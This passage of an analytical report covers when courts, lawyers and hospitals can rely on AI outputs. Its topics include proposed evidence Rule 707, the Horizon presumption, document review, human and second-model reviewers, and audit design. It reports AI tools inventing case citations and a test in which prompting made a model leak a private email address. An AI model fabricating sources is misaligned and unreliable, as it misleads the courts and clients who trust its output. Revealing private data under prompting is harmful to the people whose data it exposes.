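Many opponents thought the rule unnecessary. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. According to testimony in an Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing packet, parties were unlikely to risk offering such technical evidence without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objected instead that the wording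 would let in more unreliable evidence, because a party might read it as permission to do without an expert.

Supporters replied that the problem already existed. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases, and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but an AI tool's inference from the messages about who knows whom is the kind of conclusion an expert would give. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny. She answered the fear that the rule would invite AI evidence without experts by saying that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed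 the rule, because AI outputs often function like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*).

Redundancy is a weaker objection to the rule than breadth. If judges already apply Rule 702 to this evidence, a second rule that repeats its conditions should change little. But "machine-generated" might cover emails and faxes and force parties to argue about technology that nobody doubts.

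In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to address several of these criticisms. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as, according to the accompanying note, convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

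That exception would let a track record partly replace an expert. The note goes further for systems that nobody can explain. Judges should usually exclude their output, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and using validation studies to show that it rarely errs. This is close to London's view of unexplained medical AI. A claim of 97% accuracy would not be enough by itself, because the note also tells judges to ask whether the validation took place in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether the training data represent the relevant population, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system.

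Furman reports that the committee sent the redraft for further study instead of publishing it for comment. The Justice Department still preferred no rule. It doubted that judges could easily apply the definition of AI to tools that combine AI with other technology.

The promised conference took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. It was meant to consider whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were needed and, if so, how to word them (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). On the opening panel, specialists from OpenAI and Meta discussed how hard deepfakes are to detect (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). No decision to adopt or abandon Rule 707 appears to have followed, though Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. In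 May the committee's chair had noted that even a draft published that summer could not take effect before December 2028, so a year's delay would push the earliest date to about December 2029.

Another approach, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, is to treat statements by AI as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to AI and use the existing rules to decide which statements to admit, according to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. This would stop an officer from simply reporting that ChatGPT had named the culprit. The federal committee doubts that current hearsay law applies, since its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Many of the exceptions to hearsay also depend on reasons to think a person was sincere,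 and judges would have to decide how those apply to software. (The abstract says that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the 2025 wording, but the committee was still working on its replacement.)

### When courts presume the computer is right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission criticised it, and courts returned to an older presumption about mechanical instruments.

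Presuming that a device works properly saves needless work when the device is a speed camera or an office clock, but it did great harm in the Post Office cases. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions of people who ran local post offices, relying on shortfalls shown by an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

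A system like Horizon can have an excellent overall record and still provide poor evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts every month, and the software reports a false shortfall once in 1,000 closings. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it reports false shortfalls at ten honest branches a month. If ten other branches really are stealing, half of the reported shortfalls are false. Prosecutors see only the accounts that show a shortfall, so they need the system's record for those accounts.

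The presumption can be rebutted, but a sub-postmaster needed the error logs to do so, and Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, and the Post Office held those logs. At the trial of Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, the defence complained that it had not received enough information about the system, but the judge let the trial continue.

*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Paul Marshall and colleagues, 2021) proposed a two-stage alternative. A party that relies on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and how the organisation manages them. If the disclosure gave reason for doubt, the party would then have to prove that the record was reliable. This seems fair, since whoever runs the system can produce its fault records far more easily than an opponent can discover them.

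The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on the presumption that computer records are correct. It asked whether the law should treat evidence from specialised software differently from routine items such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) covers a later report that makes recommendations on witness statements and expert evidence. Those recommendations concern how people prepare documents, which is a separate question from whether courts should keep the presumption.

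Even a well-drafted presumption would suit AI badly, because it assumes that a machine in working order gives the right result. A language model can be in perfect working order and still give three wrong answers in a hundred.

### Sorting documents by machine

Before a trial, each side often has to search its files and give the other side the relevant ones. In large cases there may be millions of files. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal judge in New York approved a process in which lawyers label a sample of documents and a program learns to sort the rest. The English High Court approved a similar process in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in 2016.

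To estimate how many relevant documents the program missed, lawyers draw a random sample from the documents it rejected and count the relevant ones. Suppose the program selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and 80,000 of those are relevant. Reviewers read 2,400 of the 900,000 it rejected and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests the program missed about 9,000 relevant documents and found roughly 90% of the total. Allowing for chance, the figure is probably between 86% and 93%.

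This is unusually good evidence because the sample comes from the documents in dispute. The parties don't need to rely on results from another case, whereas a hospital has to ask whether last year's patients resemble the current one.

Another reason to rely on machine-assisted review is that people who read every document also miss many relevant ones. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) found that two machine-assisted methods identified about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while human reviewers who read everything identified 59%. At $1 a document, having people read the rejected pile in the example would cost $900,000, and they might still miss a third of the relevant documents in it.

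Courts ask for a reasonable search in proportion to the case, so they can tolerate some misses. But documents differ in importance, so a good success rate can hide a terrible error. A search that finds 90% of relevant documents may miss the one email that would have decided the case. Lawyers can reduce that risk by searching separately for messages between the main people involved. They also tend to look more closely at documents that may contain confidential legal advice, because disclosing one by mistake does more harm than an ordinary miss.

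### Citations that lawyers must check

Courts are much stricter about the cases a lawyer cites. A lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that relied on six decisions ChatGPT had invented. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. It warned that lawyers who give a court false material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation. In September, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated.

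These penalties have not ended the practice. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reported in July that sanctions were still mounting. Judges have made similar mistakes. A federal judge in New Jersey blamed a flawed 2025 opinion on an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology from his chambers (Bloomberg Government, *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025).

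Specialised research tools do better than a chatbot working from memory, but their record is mixed. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products in 2024 and found that the tools gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Providers have since replaced those versions. In an October 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall on legal research questions, compared with 69% for lawyers.

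Even if the tools can outperform lawyers, the arithmetic of a single filing explains much of why lawyers must check them. Suppose a tool invents one citation in a hundred. A brief with 20 citations then has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. To bring that below 1%, the tool would have to invent fewer than one in 2,000. Looking up a case takes perhaps two minutes, or $10 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If a fake does $5,000 of harm, checking a citation is worthwhile whenever the chance that citation is fake is above 0.2%.

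Reading each decision to confirm that it supports the point takes longer, but lawyers already had that duty when a junior colleague did the research.

The legal profession does accept records of reliability for other work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a program on a smaller set of contracts may not need to read every contract it later summarises.

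### Who bears the error

The law treats citations and document review differently mostly because of the effort needed to check them and the harm an error can do. A citation takes little effort to check, and a false one can mislead a judge whose ruling others will follow. A rejected document takes about as much effort to read as any other, and most contain nothing of interest.

The remaining difference is who suffers from a mistake. A lawyer who skips the check saves time, but the client may lose the case, and the opponent has to pay someone to look for decisions that don't exist. Sanctions make the lawyer bear part of that loss. In document review, the party that would lose from a bad search can ask for the sample results and argue for a larger sample.

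Horizon failed on all these counts. The Post Office could have checked its fault records at modest cost, a mistake could send somebody to prison, and the people accused bore nearly all the harm without access to the evidence. Presuming that the computer was right made sense only if one looked only at how often it was right. The drug dog is a less extreme case, but the motorist still bears the harm of a false alert, and a police force that keeps no field records loses one way of noticing false alerts.

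Better tools could change the calculation for citations. If a research system invented one case in 100,000, checking a citation would be worth $10 only if a fake one did about $1 million of damage. Courts might still require the check, because whoever signs a filing must answer for it. Its purpose would then be to assign responsibility, since it would catch very few errors.

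## Whether human reviewers and second models catch the errors

Courts can require lawyers to check citations because anyone can look up a case. Most rules for relying on AI also require a person to check the answer, but that person often has no way to look it up. The pharmacist who receives a referred question may know no more about the drugs than the system does. The review then helps only if the pharmacist can tell wrong answers from right ones in some other way, such as by knowing the patient.

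When errors are rare, even a fairly good reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Of the AI's answers to the 10,000 drug questions, 300 are wrong. If each question is a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", overriding a right answer always produces an error. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers and overrides only 2% of the right ones corrects 150 errors and introduces 194, so the hospital ends up with 344 errors instead of 300. At that catch rate, the review reduces errors only if the reviewer overrides fewer than about 1.5% of the right answers.

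### Two ways to fail

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person over-relies by accepting wrong answers and under-relies by rejecting right ones. The simplest measures are the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that these measures can count agreement as reliance even when the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

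Newer studies ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. This gives two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

If a pharmacist starts out wrong on 100 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 60 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. A hospital should count those separately, because the review is unlikely to catch them.

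### Forgetting how rare something is

Base rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging evidence about it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test finds 8 of the 10 cancers and raises 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result, or about 7%, have cancer. Many people, including doctors, put the figure near 80%. A reviewer who makes this mistake will take an AI system's warning of a rare disease too seriously.

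In their experiment, 46 people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after seeing an AI tool's answer. The instructions made clear that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each tool.

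| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

People apparently noticed that the second tool favoured dengue, and they discounted its advice even when it was right. The advice still moved their answers towards dengue, and as the trials went on they chose dengue more often even before seeing it.

The experiment shows that people react to a pattern in a system's errors, but it is weaker evidence of how they would review a good system. Both tools were wrong half the time. The researchers also generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was not rare among the cases, and treating it as rare could make a participant less accurate.

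### Showing reviewers the record

A hospital could tell its reviewers how accurate the system is, but people do not always use such figures sensibly. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception trusted the machine more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed this effect.

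Later results are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a study in which both the AI's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected how often they agreed with it, and another in which stated accuracy had no significant effect. When people predicted incomes, they trusted the AI more when it was more confident, but seeing its confidence did not make them more accurate. In a study summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), which varied stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence together, confidence had little effect on trust. In Cau and Spano's own experiment, 288 people decided on loan applications. Those with AI help saw its prediction, confidence and accuracy, and relied on it more when its confidence was high.

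Telling people an AI system's track record can change how much they follow it without helping them spot its errors, and they may still follow it too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. If it was about that accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

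### When a person improves on the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

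When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

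Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this could reflect other differences between the studies.

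"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a hospital doesn't know which is better until it has tested both. Picking the higher of two uncertain scores also makes the standard slightly too high. But the findings undermine the assumption that a person's approval makes an answer safer. If pharmacists are worse than the system at some questions, sending them those questions may add errors as well as cost.

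### Why approval becomes a habit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without looking for or properly weighing other evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this bias combines with fatigue from repeated approval requests until review becomes a reflex. The habit is partly reasonable, because a pharmacist who approves every answer from the drug system will be right 97% of the time, and carefully checking 100 answers will turn up about three errors.

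Rare errors are also harder to see. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, usually 10% of cases or fewer. This prevalence effect occurs in both simulated airport screening and real breast screening. But people can also make more mistakes on common cases. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified galaxies that an AI system had referred. When most of the galaxies were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type, apparently because they expected a more even mix. A referral rule changes the mix of cases reviewers see, which can change their accuracy, so their record on ordinary cases may not apply to referred ones.

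Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested review more directly. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. These reviewers could run and test the code, which is more than many reviewers of AI answers can do.

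### Planted errors, first opinions and reasons

A hospital could plant known errors among the answers to keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks contained an obvious failure, which worked somewhat like a planted error that the reviewer discovers. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The extra attention seems to fade quickly, although the second figure comes from only six people.

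Telling reviewers what they missed may help more. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that increase, since there was no comparison group that continued without feedback.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved reliance. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, nor did two common kinds of explanation. Most of these experiments used members of the public rather than professionals. Reviewers who answer first spend as long as they would without AI, so this makes most sense for a sample of cases or for those with the highest stakes.

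There is less evidence on whether making reviewers give reasons helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an AI system asked people questions about their decision, and they became more likely to follow its right suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Requiring reviewers to write a reason might have a similar effect, but they could learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

### Loss of skill

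Reviewers may get worse at a task that they mostly leave to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two short periods without random assignment, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

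A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors did better with AI, but had no significant gain or loss afterwards.

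The trials measured different growths, and the Polish doctors' unassisted procedures took place while AI was in routine use. Without it, the doctors may have been less attentive rather than less able. In other fields, *Brainrot* (2026) reports a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI help were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to review it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but those who kept reasoning for themselves developed more skill. This evidence is a good reason to retest reviewers after they have used a system for a while, though it does not establish that reviewers generally lose their skills.

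### A second model as reviewer

A second AI model is cheaper than a pharmacist and doesn't get tired. If two systems are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. But models that learn from similar text in similar ways often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

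both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these figures to two systems that answer yes-or-no questions with a 5% error rate:

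| Correlation | Both wrong | First system's errors that the second exposes | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 70% | 1.6% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Agreement is still useful at these correlations, since it cuts the error rate by more than half. But a hospital that assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about six. Choosing a model from another family helped little in the experiment, because differences in accuracy between models mattered more than the lower correlation.

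Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes about as informative as two independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote overall. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. Some of the "errors" may be debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included sentences that divided those people.

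Models tend to make the same mistakes even on questions with one clearly correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Some of it may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

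Even an estimate that accounts for the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including some of the leading ones from earlier this year. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics questions, more than twice the 2.3% that a statistical model based on correlations had predicted.

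Second models are more useful for raising objections than for confirming answers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak had created the seven that they all missed by deleting information. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the best reviewer made 512 comments. Someone would have to read them all, and pooling the systems would add many more.

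A hospital can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

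### Auditing the reviewer

Reviewers, whether people or models, also make errors, and the hospital should measure how often. A general test of a reviewer's knowledge isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches the first system's actual errors. Auditors can mix 100 past wrong answers into the review queue, making sure that none reaches a patient. If the reviewer catches 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Auditors also need to check a sample of the reviewer's overrides, with more than one expert where possible, since doctors reviewing Utah's prescription renewals disagreed with one another.

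Suppose the audit finds that a pharmacist catches 60% of wrong answers and overrides 0.5% of right ones. Reviewing all 10,000 drug questions would leave 120 of the system's errors and add about 49 new ones, so the error rate would fall from 3% to 1.7%. The hospital can compare that gain with the cost of the reviews when it sets its threshold for referral.

An organization that uses two reviewers should test them on the same errors to see how many both miss. If a pharmacist misses 40% of 300 errors and a model misses 30%, both would miss 36 (12%) if their misses were independent, but 90 if the pharmacist missed every error the model missed.

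## What a reliance policy must specify

A hospital that has measured its system and its reviewers still has to decide what staff may do with each answer. A reliance policy settles this before the answers arrive. Otherwise staff can explain away any failure afterwards, for instance by deciding that a question about an infant was never really covered. The hospital with the drug system might write:

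| Element | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Pharmacists' questions about whether two drugs are safe together, but not about doses |
| What counts as an error | Any answer that conflicts with the reference work; a dangerous pair called safe is a grave error |
| Class whose record applies | Routine questions (common drugs, ordinary adult patients) |
| Highest tolerable error rate | 2%, counting each grave error as ten |
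| Cases referred | All unusual questions, and any the pharmacist doubts |
| Random audit | 50 accepted answers a week |
| What ends the permission | An audit alarm, a new model or database, a new ward, or 12 months |
| Redress | The chief pharmacist answers complaints, and the hospital pays for harm |

### Deciding what counts as an error

An error can arise outside the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed. The hospital should therefore count every wrong answer that reaches a pharmacist, even if the fault lies in the drug database.

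Pan and colleagues would also count a right answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. That makes sense if the pharmacist repeats the reasoning to a patient. They count declining to answer for lack of support as a success. A system that declined every question would then have a perfect record, so the policy should also track how often the system answers.

Weighting errors by their cost can change the decision. Suppose an ordinary error costs $2,000 and a grave one $20,000, so each grave error counts as ten ordinary ones. The system made 90 errors on 9,000 routine questions, an unweighted rate of 1%. The weighted rate is 1.9% if nine of those errors were grave and 2.8% if 18 were, and the hospital can accept these answers only in the first case.

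Averages can also hide a weakness that appears only under certain conditions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains how the audit firm Eticas grades a system by its worst result. In its example, drawn from published tests, an old model, GPT-4-0314, had to keep an email address private. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials with no encouragement, 51% after one example of a model doing so, and 84% after three. The average of 45% matches none of these conditions, and Eticas gives the model its lowest grade because of the 84% result.

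Grading by the worst result suits data leaks, since attackers look for the weakest point. It is less fair for comparing two systems in ordinary use, because the system that is tested more has more chances to do badly. Eticas has published its full thresholds only for this example, so outsiders can't check how it grades other risks.

The tolerable error rate must be based on the consequences in the particular use, as in Chow's rule. Yorke cites a British government testing framework whose example threshold requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be adequate for sorting letters, but for drug questions it would allow ten times the hospital's limit.

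### An audit design

Suppose the answers that the hospital accepts have a 1% error rate. Each week it picks 50 of them at random, checks them and raises an alarm if it finds three or more errors. The chance of a false alarm is 1 minus the chances of finding zero, one or two errors:

1 − (0.99⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.01² × 0.99⁴⁸) ≈ 1.4%.

That is about one false alarm every 72 weeks. If the error rate rises to 5%, the same calculation gives a 46% chance of an alarm each week, so the hospital would notice after just over two weeks on average. Larger samples do better:

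| Answers checked each week | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Chance of catching a rise to 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 19% | 46% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 35% | 74% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 56% | 94% |

Whether a larger sample is worth its cost depends on how often the error rate rises. Suppose the hospital accepts 1,000 answers a week, each check costs $40 and each error costs $2,000. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% then adds $80,000 a week in costs. Checking 200 answers a week instead of 50 costs $6,000 more and catches the rise about 1.1 weeks sooner on average, which saves about $89,000. The larger sample pays for itself only if such rises happen more than about once every 15 weeks.

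Pooling weeks improves the audit without any extra checking. Over four weeks, the weekly rule has a 5.4% chance of at least one false alarm and a 57% chance of catching a rise to 3%. If the hospital instead pools the four samples and raises an alarm at five errors in 200, the chance of a false alarm is about the same (5.2%), but the chance of catching the rise is 72%.

The drawback is that a sudden failure could continue for four weeks. The hospital can guard against this by also raising an alarm whenever it finds four errors in one week. This alarm would go off by chance in fewer than 0.2% of weeks, and it would catch a jump to a 20% error rate almost every time.

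These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they miss one in five, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the chance that the weekly sample of 50 detects it falls from 46% to 32%.

### Ending and restarting the permission

After an alarm, the hospital sends every question to a pharmacist while it looks for the cause. A week of 50 answers without an error is too little evidence to resume relying on the system, because it is compatible with an error rate as high as 5.8%.

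Requiring 149 answers without an error would rule out error rates above 2% with 95% confidence, but an acceptable system with a 1% error rate would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to ten errors in 850 answers gives the same protection, and that system would pass about three times in four. At 1,000 answers a week, this test takes less than a week, and the pharmacists are already checking those answers.

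The permission should also specify the version of the system whose track record justified it. Pan and colleagues want organisations to record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. This takes a lot of work, but the retest can be small if the change is small.

A provider may not announce a change at all. Yorke's experiment suggests that a hospital could still notice one with little effort by asking the drug system the same 200 questions every week and counting the changed answers, without knowing which answers were right. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without altering it, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.8% of labels. Altered set-ups disagreed with the original on 5.0% to 11.6%. If the drug system varied as much, the hospital would expect about six changed answers from ordinary variation,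 but between 10 and 23 after a change of set-up.

Yorke's own comparison has the problem this test is meant to detect. The five repeats ran about five months after the original runs and used a general model name instead of a dated version, so changes the provider made in between may explain some of the differences.

The policy still needs an end date because the right answers can change while the system's answers stay the same. If the policy must be renewed every year, the hospital has to check new cases even if nothing seems to have changed.

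### The main policies compared

The costs below use the earlier figures for 10,000 drug questions ($40 a review and $2,000 an error) and assume that the pharmacist is always right.

| Policy | What it assumes | Where it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept by average record | New cases have the same mix as old ones | Rare, difficult cases | $600,000 |
| Accept by class | The hospital has named the classes that matter | Differences nobody recorded | $220,000 |
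| Refer by score | Scores separate right answers from wrong ones | Confident errors | $180,000 |
| Release in stages | Early cases resemble later ones | Updates, or hard cases that arrive late | $238,000 |
| Check everything | Reviewers can recognise errors | Habitual approval | $400,000 |
| Do not use | People do well enough without the system | Overworked or less accurate staff | $400,000 |

In a staged release, pharmacists review the first 1,000 answers, and the hospital then accepts answers by class. The hospital spends the extra $18,000 to protect against an early mistake about which questions are easy. The last row assumes that a pharmacist takes as long to answer a question as to review an answer.

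Checking every answer can be the most expensive policy. If the pharmacist is as fallible as the one in the earlier reviewer audit, about 169 errors remain and the total cost is about $737,000, more than the hospital would lose by accepting every answer unchecked.

Referring by score costs least in this example because the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well. A law firm whose scores hardly do so would do better to accept answers by class. Policies can also be combined. For example, a hospital can introduce the system in stages, exclude classes with bad records, and apply a score threshold to the rest. If the hospital has no relevant track record for the system and a wrong answer could kill someone, it should not use the system until it has gathered evidence without relying on the answers.

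### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Yorke's study of public services, published in November 2026, shows why a policy needs to specify more than overall accuracy. Its eight set-ups were almost equally accurate but disagreed on about a quarter of the parliamentary questions. For 17.9% of the questions, some set-ups gave the same label as the human coders and others did not. Two departments using different set-ups could therefore report the same accuracy but treat many cases differently.

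In one question, an MP asked the prime minister to help women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five set-ups labelled it law and crime, while three set-ups labelled it social welfare. Both labels are reasonable, but a ministry that counts questions by topic will get a different picture of Parliament's priorities depending on which label is used. The same five topics were the most common each time, but the top two swapped places in three of the set-ups.

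The choice of set-up also determined how many answers went to human reviewers. In every set-up, Yorke referred any answer with a score below 0.99. Under the main set-up, this rule referred 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the rest were right. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule referred only 0.9%, and just 68.7% of the rest were right. Yorke's program may have read the scores before the model reached its final answer, which could explain part of the difference. But anyone deploying such a system would have had the same problem, so deployers should retest a threshold whenever they change the set-up.

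The study covers one task and one older model, and no reviewers took part, so it does not show how often such differences matter in government.

Yorke proposes a short record to accompany any consequential use. It would state the model version and set-up, which cases the testers left out, how individual results changed between set-ups, the rule for referral, who is responsible, and what nobody has tested. Nobody has yet tried the proposal, but an organisation that had already done the tests could write the record with little effort.

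### What each party should do

Deployers should keep their own record of each question and answer, the score, the model version and what staff did. A provider's figures can help them choose a system but cannot replace results from their own cases.

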